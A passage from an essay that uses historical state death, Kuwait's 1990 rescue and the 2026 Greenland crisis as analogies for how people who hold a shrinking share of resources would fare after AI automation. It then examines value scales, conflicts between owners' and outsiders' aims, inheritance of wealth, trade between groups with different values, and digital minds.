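The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted cases of "state death", which she defines as a country's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of her book *State Death*.

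Violent state deaths have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990. Strong states still invaded weak ones, but they usually installed a friendly government and left the borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though the United States did not want either country's land.

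Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter after a war fought largely over territory. Some leaders follow it because they regard conquest as unthinkable, and others because they fear punishment or think stable borders serve their interests. She also mentions nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers far more dangerous, and trade, which let countries buy foreign resources instead of seizing them. Alliances also protected many small states. Iceland, for example, helped found NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

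All these changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the drop in conquest after 1945 which mattered most. Fazal's evidence from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries is more useful because it compares weak states with each other. African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the European empires were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same empires had opened embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and it later conquered many of them. Trade clearly did not save those states. But recognition may not have been what protected the countries with embassies and consulates, because the empires may have sent diplomats to places they already had no plans to conquer.

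The norm has also protected whole states better than parts of their territory. Altman (2020) finds in *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945* that attempts to seize part of a country remained far more common after the war than earlier researchers had thought. Modern attackers more often seize a small area and hope the victim will not fight over it. Owners who took a little of the outsiders' property each year would be using a similar method.

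Secure borders can make life worse for the people inside them. Fazal cites Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who did not need a strong army to defend his borders and could concentrate on enriching himself.

Today's small states are a misleading guide to the danger because they don't include the ones that disappeared. Luxembourg was neutral when Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940. It regained its independence both times, as have about half of the states that lost theirs by force since 1816, but too late for the Luxembourgers who had died in the meantime.

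How secure states look also depends on the period chosen, and the calm since 1945 covers only about eighty years. If a quarter of states died violently over the 129 years before 1945, the risk was roughly 0.2% a year. At that rate, a state would have about a two in three chance of dying within 500 years.

### Kuwait's rescue

In 1990 Kuwait was rich and had about 20,000 soldiers. Its neighbor Iraq had around a million, and owed Kuwait more than $10 billion for loans made during Iraq's war with Iran. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and driving down the price. On August 2 Iraqi troops invaded, and within about two days controlled the country. The emir fled to Saudi Arabia, and Iraq announced that it had annexed Kuwait.

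The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day and soon imposed sanctions. In November it authorized force if Iraq did not leave by January 15, 1991. Even the Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, voted in favor. A coalition led by the United States began bombing on January 17, started a ground offensive on February 24 and drove the Iraqis out within days. The retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

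In Fazal's view, the rescue restored Kuwait's independence and strengthened the norm against conquest. But the rescuers also had strong interests at stake. With Kuwait's oil, Iraq would have held about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and its army stood at the Saudi border. Kuwait's wealth had attracted the invader, but it also helped pay for the rescue. The exiled government still controlled huge investments abroad and contributed about $16 billion to the American war costs.

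Ethiopia had nothing comparable to attract outside help when Italy conquered it in 1935 and 1936. It belonged to the League of Nations, and President Franklin Roosevelt strongly opposed the conquest, but no country sent an army. Intervention also depends on how difficult and dangerous a rescue would be. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not fight. Fazal notes that Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons.

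A rescue that restores a state also does not protect its people from their own government. Kuwait's government, for example, has stripped some Kuwaitis of their citizenship since 2024.

### The Greenland crisis

Greenland has about 57,000 people and governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. During his first term, President Donald Trump talked about buying it. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it.

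The pressure grew in January 2026, just after American forces captured Venezuela's president. Trump said he might have to choose between Greenland and NATO, and that he did not need international law. In mid-January, Denmark and several European allies sent troops to Greenland. Officially the troops were there for an exercise aimed at Russia, but analysts saw them as a tripwire, a force too small to stop an invasion but large enough that an attacker would have to fight several countries at once.

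On January 17 Trump threatened eight European countries that had joined the deployment with a 10% tariff from February, rising to 25% in June unless Denmark agreed to sell. European politicians suspended work on a trade agreement with the United States and discussed retaliation. On January 20 Trump said there was "no going back". The next day, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out using force. Hours later he met NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte, announced the "framework of a future deal" and dropped the tariff threat.

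Some observers attribute his retreat to European resistance, and others to his own aides, who opposed an invasion. Members of Congress from both parties had also objected, and a YouGov poll had found 73% of Americans against invading and 8% in favor.

In July Trump again said the United States should control Greenland. The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement in September. Greenland's parliament approved it on November 3 by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to ABC News' *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it on November 19 by 109 votes to none. The only step left before the deal could take effect was a formal notice to Washington.

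The security deal between Denmark, Greenland and the United States keeps Greenland under Danish sovereignty. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that the deal lets the United States expand its existing base, set up defense areas at two named sites and add others later. Only NATO members may have military installations on the island. These terms will still apply if Greenland becomes independent. The deal also lets the United States block some foreign investment, according to Euronews' *Greenland deal* (2026).

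### Whether the rules failed

The day before Trump's retreat, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the same forum that the old international order was not coming back. Carney (2026), in *'The Old Order is Not Coming Back'*, describes the rules-based order as a useful fiction. Everyone knew that the strongest countries exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, but countries like Canada still benefited from open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He compares these countries to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble, though nobody believes it.

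In Carney's view, great powers had begun using trade itself as a weapon. This challenges a common reason for optimism. E-IR, a website on international relations, argues that globalization makes conflict more costly and so lets countries concentrate on their absolute gains. Carney replies in effect that the same ties let the stronger partner threaten the weaker one and punish it with tariffs, without using military force.

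Carney also thinks that giving in will not keep a country safe. A country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one accepts what it gets, which he calls "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He recommends that middle powers form coalitions on particular issues and share the cost of becoming less dependent. He says bullying also hurts strong countries, because their allies will look for other partners. Assadi similarly argues that seizing property frightens owners who were not victims themselves.

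The Greenland case supports Carney's claim that the rules had become unreliable. The United States had recognized Danish sovereignty over the island several times, most clearly in its 1951 defense agreement with Denmark, but this did not prevent the threats. The agreement that ended the crisis gives the United States lasting rights, and Trump described it as "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* (2026).

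Yet the weaker side kept its territory, and Danish and Greenlandic leaders say the agreement respects their sovereignty and right to self-determination. The military concessions are also smaller than they sound, because the 1951 agreement already let the United States operate bases in Greenland with Danish consent. The United States once had about 10,000 personnel there, compared with about 150 in early 2026.

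Which reading is more convincing depends partly on the baseline. The deal is a success for Greenland compared with annexation, but compared with its position before the threats, Greenland has lost some control over who may build and invest there, and a future independent government will inherit that loss. An assessor who checks only whether the border moved will miss it. Rules still helped Greenland by giving the allies a shared reason to object and the Danes a clear position to defend, although troops, trade and American public opinion probably did more to deter annexation.

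Restricting access to AI chips gives strong states another way to apply pressure without invading. Carney said in his speech that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant companies that run data centers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers data centers outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import. China can respond by building its own chips or withholding goods that America needs. A small country whose hospitals and tax office depended on foreign AI would have far fewer ways to respond.

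### Which protections the outsiders would share

The analogy fits countries that lack advanced AI much better than it fits individual outsiders living in a country that leads in AI. Some entries below are guesses about a world that does not yet exist.

| What protects small states | A country without leading AI | Outsiders in a country that leads in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival powers to turn to | Yes, if several powers have advanced AI | Only if the owners are divided and want their support |
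| Territory of their own | Yes | No |
| Recognition as equals | Yes, as a state | Yes, while the law treats them as equal citizens |
| An attacker's fear of resistance | Less as machines replace soldiers | Little if machines also run the police |
| Voters in the stronger country | Yes, while their votes count | They are those voters |

A state is not always safer when its neighbors are rivals. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Fazal finds that states located between rivals were especially likely to lose their independence. Denmark could turn to allies that were rich, armed and unwilling to let a border be changed by force. Outsiders would need similar allies among the owners, and those allies would need a reason to take their side. Kuwait could offer oil, but people whose labor has lost its value may have little to offer a protector.

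Territory matters because it gives a people their own courts, police and taxes. Greenland's parliament could vote on the agreement, and the Danish government could invite foreign troops. Outsiders who live scattered among the owners have no government of their own to call in foreign help. They depend on the law of a state that the owners may control, so the security of property within a state is a better guide to their safety than the security of small countries.

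Recognition would probably last longer if the owners were human, because they would share a language, a history and often family ties with some of the outsiders. Even so, the European empires show how easily people can deny others equal standing. If AI systems held the power, humans could end up like the African and Asian states that had commercial treaties but no embassies, trading with stronger powers for years without joining the group whose borders those powers respected.

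The protection that small states get from voters abroad depends directly on the outsiders' influence. In January 2026, Americans who did not want to invade Greenland could tell their representatives so, and those representatives could make it harder for the president to act. Most of those Americans are outsiders. If they lost their political influence, Greenlanders would lose one of the things that makes an invasion politically difficult for an American president.

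## Whether a share of the long-run future matters apart from welfare

Suppose the outsiders are as safe as anyone can be, are healthy and content, and will always keep their 500 units. They still have almost no say in how the owners use the other 9,500 units, which are most of the world's resources.

Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes light of this loss. The essay addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". It argues that a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture the gains from AI, and that everyone else would be fine even if they did. Because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the essay describes the worst case as owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. That should reassure anyone who wants a pleasant place to live. But the essay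 also urges its readers to spend the next few years trying to make a mark on history instead of getting rich, which would be odd advice if people wanted only comfort.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats comfort and influence as separate problems. According to the paper, AI could give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy, but a few people could also seize power, one set of values could become permanent, and countries or companies could race to grab resources beyond Earth. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds up research dramatically.

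### Aims about one's own life and aims about the world

Self-regarding aims concern a person's own life, including food, health and friends. World-directed aims concern how things go elsewhere, such as saving a species, spreading a religion or preventing animal suffering, even if the person never sees the result. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will make good use of the future, argues that self-regarding aims usually bring quickly diminishing returns. A tenth house adds little to its owner's life, but someone who wants to prevent suffering may value the thousandth rescued animal as much as the first.

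If value rises logarithmically with resources, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, whereas if it rises linearly, every added unit does.

| Outsiders' amount | Logarithmic value (base 10) | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (before) | 1.7 | 50 |
| 500 (after) | 2.7 | 500 |
| 5,000 (an even split) | 3.7 | 5,000 |

Going from 50 to 500 gives the outsiders half of what they would have gained from an even split if their aims are logarithmic, but only 9% if their aims are linear.

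The two scales also lead to different attitudes to risk. Suppose the outsiders could trade their 500 units for a 10% chance of getting all 10,000 and a 90% chance of getting 1. On the linear scale the gamble is worth about 1,001, twice what they have. On the logarithmic scale it is worth 0.4, far less than the 2.7 they have. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think most people value power in the logarithmic way and would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. This preference is a good reason to guarantee everyone control over their own life, but it doesn't show that people with that guarantee want nothing more.

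Some self-regarding aims are hard to satisfy. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Some world-directed aims, however, need few resources. Outsiders whose only wish for the wider world is to preserve Earth's existing species might need 20 units, which they could supply themselves. Bostrom and colleagues call such values "resource-satiable" and argue that a very rich society should satisfy them if they have some support and nobody objects except to the resources required. In an extreme case, it might hardly matter whether a rich state gave 0.1% or 10% of its income to such causes, as long as it gave something.

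### When the owners' projects count against the outsiders' values

Now take outsiders who want to reduce animal suffering, value each unit they spend on it equally, and spend everything they have on it. If the owners' projects have no effect on animals, the outsiders clearly gain, because they can spend 500 units instead of 50. But suppose that every unit the owners use causes as much suffering as the outsiders can prevent with a tenth of a unit. The net result by the outsiders' values is then

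Net value = outsiders' amount − 0.1 × owners' amount

This is 50 − 5 = 45 before the change and 500 − 950 = −450 afterwards. The outsiders have ten times the resources they had before, and nobody has taken anything from them, but by their own values the world has become much worse.

| Value to the outsiders of each unit the owners use | Net value before | Net value after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 (the owners' projects help) | 55 | 1,450 |
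| 0 (neutral) | 50 | 500 |
| −0.02 | 49 | 310 |
| −0.05 | 47.5 | 25 |
| −0.1 | 45 | −450 |

The change is a loss by the outsiders' values if each unit the owners use does more harm than the outsiders could undo with about 0.048 units. The formula resembles Grieco's, but the states he describes fear that a stronger partner will attack them, while these outsiders are in no danger.

If the economy doubled again to 20,000 units and the shares stayed the same, the outsiders' net value would fall to −900. With harm at one tenth, growth helps the outsiders only if they hold more than about 9% of the total. If their share had fallen from 50% to only 10%, their net value would still have risen from 45 to 100. So an assessor has to ask both how far the share has fallen and whether the two groups' aims conflict.

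A net value of −450 measures how the world is going by the outsiders' values, not how well they live. Many people would deny that suffering on a distant planet makes your own life worse if you never learn of it. An assessor who looks only at incomes will miss the loss, but it is equally wrong to subtract 950 from the outsiders' income and call them poor.

The figure also doesn't show that the owners have wronged anyone. If they build temples to a god the outsiders reject, every temple may count as a loss by the outsiders' values, but people who believe in religious freedom have to tolerate other people's temples. If the owners' projects make animals suffer, the case that they are doing wrong is much stronger, though the victims are the animals, not the outsiders.

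### Whether aims would conflict

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this agreement probably won't last, because people agree on these things partly for their usefulness in reaching almost any goal. Once people have plenty of them, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, about which they may disagree. For example, a hedonist, who values only pleasure, and someone who values getting what one wants can both support building hospitals. With far better technology, the hedonist might create minds that are always blissful but want hardly anything, and the other person might consider those minds nearly worthless. The essay compares this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 meters but far apart after 100 miles.

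Better advice from AI might not bring them back together. The owners could ask only how to get what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their views. The owners might become more generous once they had satisfied their own wants, but today's billionaires give little reason to expect this. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People a million times richer might behave differently.

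The treatment of digital minds is one likely source of conflict. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may become cheap to create huge numbers of them, and that they could suffer inside a processor without anyone noticing, because they would have no cry or facial expression. Outsiders who cared about such minds could treat their own well and still have no control over most of them.

### Who inherits the long-run future

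Trammell and Patel, who argue on economic grounds that the outsiders' share will shrink, also consider who would own most of the world in the long run. Today, young people catch up with their elders by working. They save part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. After full automation, young people would have no valuable labor to sell, so a family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on.

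Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to the capital owners who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and prevent themselves and their heirs from spending too much. The right amount of risk comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything after enough time.

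Differences in saving can have a similar effect without any luck or cheating. Suppose two families start with 50 units each and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half of what it earns. After 50 years the first family has about 5,870 units and the second about 573. The second family is about 11 times as rich as when it started, but its share has fallen from 50% to 9%. The family members who spent the money have little to complain about, since they enjoyed it, but their grandchildren never made that choice.

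Someone who wants to help future people has a reason to save, but Forethought points out that patient people can want anything, including more galaxies for themselves. Patience therefore may not favor good values. The most important decisions may also come before patient savers have caught up.

Governments could change who inherits the future, for example by taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones, as Trammell and Patel suggest. But they note that if a government permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, the future might belong to the people with the most children. A rule that stops one group from taking over may therefore help another do so.

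### Starting positions that become permanent

Astral Codex Ten traces the idea of a permanent underclass partly to Trammell and Patel and partly to the writer Rudolf Laine, who worries less about poverty than about a society in which nobody can rise. Money has often failed to buy the best talent. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and gave it more money for most of its history, but SpaceX did far better. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run copies of the best AI researcher, and a talented newcomer without money has no advantage left. Laine expects, at best, something like a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where people are important because of what a relative did before AI took over.

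A small share matters more when it is permanent. If an outsider's family has a 10% chance of joining the owners in each generation, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten generations. If the chance per generation is 0.1%, the ten-generation chance is 1%. The gap between rich and poor could be the same in both societies, so measuring only the gap would miss the difference in mobility.

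People who are rich when AI arrives may not stay rich. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from permutation, in which people change places in the ranking. Rapid technological change can ruin investors who cannot move their money in time, while a few gamblers make fortunes. But this reshuffling could end after the transition, because capital is easier to pass on than talent and longer lives would let people keep it themselves. The people on top at that point could then owe a permanent position to luck.

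### Trade between people who value different things

Groups with different values can often do better by making a deal than by competing for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each group has an even chance of winning complete control. It values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so competing has an expected value of 50. Instead, the groups could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, and keep examples of every species. If each group values that outcome at 60, both prefer it to competing.

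A deal could also help the outsiders whose net value is −450. Suppose the owners could avoid all the harm to animals at a cost of 190 units, or 2% of what they have. If the outsiders paid them 200 units to do so, both groups would gain. The owners would end up with 9,510 units, and the outsiders would have 300, with no harm to animals to subtract.

But the outsiders would bargain from a weak position. They would be willing to give up all 500 units to stop the harm, since 0 is better than −450. Tomasik accepts that such compromises give more to whoever has more power.

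People who cared nothing for animals could even threaten to mistreat them just to be paid not to. *Convergence and Compromise* describes such a threat and doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented it. Laws that protect the property of the people being threatened would not be enough, because those people would be paying to protect the animals.

Trade also achieves less when both sides' aims are linear. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two such groups with equal resources can at most double what each achieves by trading, even if they find a project that suits both almost perfectly. The paper predicts much larger gains from what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

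In a version with the report's figures, 100 people share 10,000 units equally, and each values a unit spent on their own projects 50 times as much as a unit spent on a common cause, such as preventing extinctions. Acting alone, each person spends their 100 units on private projects and gets a value of 100. If they all agree to spend everything on the common cause, it receives 10,000 units, which each person values at 200. But if one owner holds 9,500 units, that owner refuses the agreement, because it would give them a value of only 200, compared with 9,500 from private projects. The distribution of resources can therefore change what the future contains even if nobody's values change.

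This argument for spreading resources widely does not assume that anyone is owed a share. It does require some way to make people contribute, since everyone would prefer that others pay. Governments solve this problem with taxes, and *Moral public goods are a big deal* finds that solving it with voluntary contracts is surprisingly hard, even with help from advanced AI. The result also depends on what people want. With some other preferences, spreading resources would reduce spending on the common cause, and the cause itself might be bad.

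### Whether anyone is owed a share

A defender of the rising-tide argument can reply that nobody is owed a fixed share of the future. Bostrom and colleagues describe a scheme that shows how strange fixed shares could be. Digital minds with the vote could win elections by copying themselves. To prevent this, Bostrom and colleagues consider making votes hereditary. Anyone who created a new voter would have to give it part of their own vote, so each "clan" would keep the same total however large it grew. But if two clans started with equal votes and one grew to 2 members and the other to 200, each member of the smaller clan would have 100 times as much say as each member of the larger one.

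They do think everyone is owed some of the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears part of the risk of its development, so fairness requires that she gain if it goes well. Outsiders who are rich and safe have arguably been compensated for that risk. The example does not support a claim to any particular percentage of influence. It is easier to defend a claim to take part in certain irreversible decisions, such as who may settle other star systems.

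Another reply is that the newcomers' aims may count too. If AI systems hold the 9,500 units and have experiences that matter, then, as Barnett's impartial argument implies, their use of those units could be good in itself. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two attitudes to such a future. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about, even if nothing in it was morally offensive. The "worthy successor" view holds that a great future has to differ radically from humanity today, perhaps in its values as well as its inhabitants. Someone who takes the second view may see an outcome as progress even if it is a loss by the outsiders' present values.

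But whoever controls the technology could choose what the newcomers want. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility of digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. If their interests matter, we have reason to treat them well and perhaps to share resources with them, but this does not give their makers a right to decide everyone else's future.

### The comparison with generational change

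Almost everyone who was alive in 1800 has lost all say in how we live, which is a much bigger loss than a fall from 50% to 5%. Many of their values are also less common now, and few people regret that the defenders of slavery lost the argument. So people are not wronged merely because their values are defeated or their share of influence shrinks.

We can't safely conclude that future changes in values will also be for the better. Forethought notes that we judge the past by values that past changes gave us, so those changes look like progress. Liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them did better economically, and that reason could disappear once human labor has no economic value. Many reforms also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike, which animals cannot do and digital minds might be built never to do. Some past changes, such as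 the rise of factory farming since 1900, were not improvements by everyone's standards.

The AI case also differs from ordinary generational change in several ways:

| | Ordinary generational change | Owners and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains influence | Everyone's children, though not equally | The owners and their heirs, or AI systems |
| When people lose it | Mostly in old age and at death | In the middle of their lives |
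| How values change | Largely through upbringing, argument and experience | Largely through who owns the resources |
| Whether later people can change course | Usually | Perhaps not |

Parents who lose influence to their children have already had influence themselves, and have usually helped to shape the people who succeed them. The outsiders lose influence to their contemporaries, and their children may never have any.

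Generational change also takes power from the most powerful. If the owners lived for thousands of years, or left AI systems to carry out their wishes forever, they would escape the process that is supposed to make the outsiders' loss acceptable. An outsider can consistently accept that later generations will replace their values and still object to the owners' values being permanently exempt.
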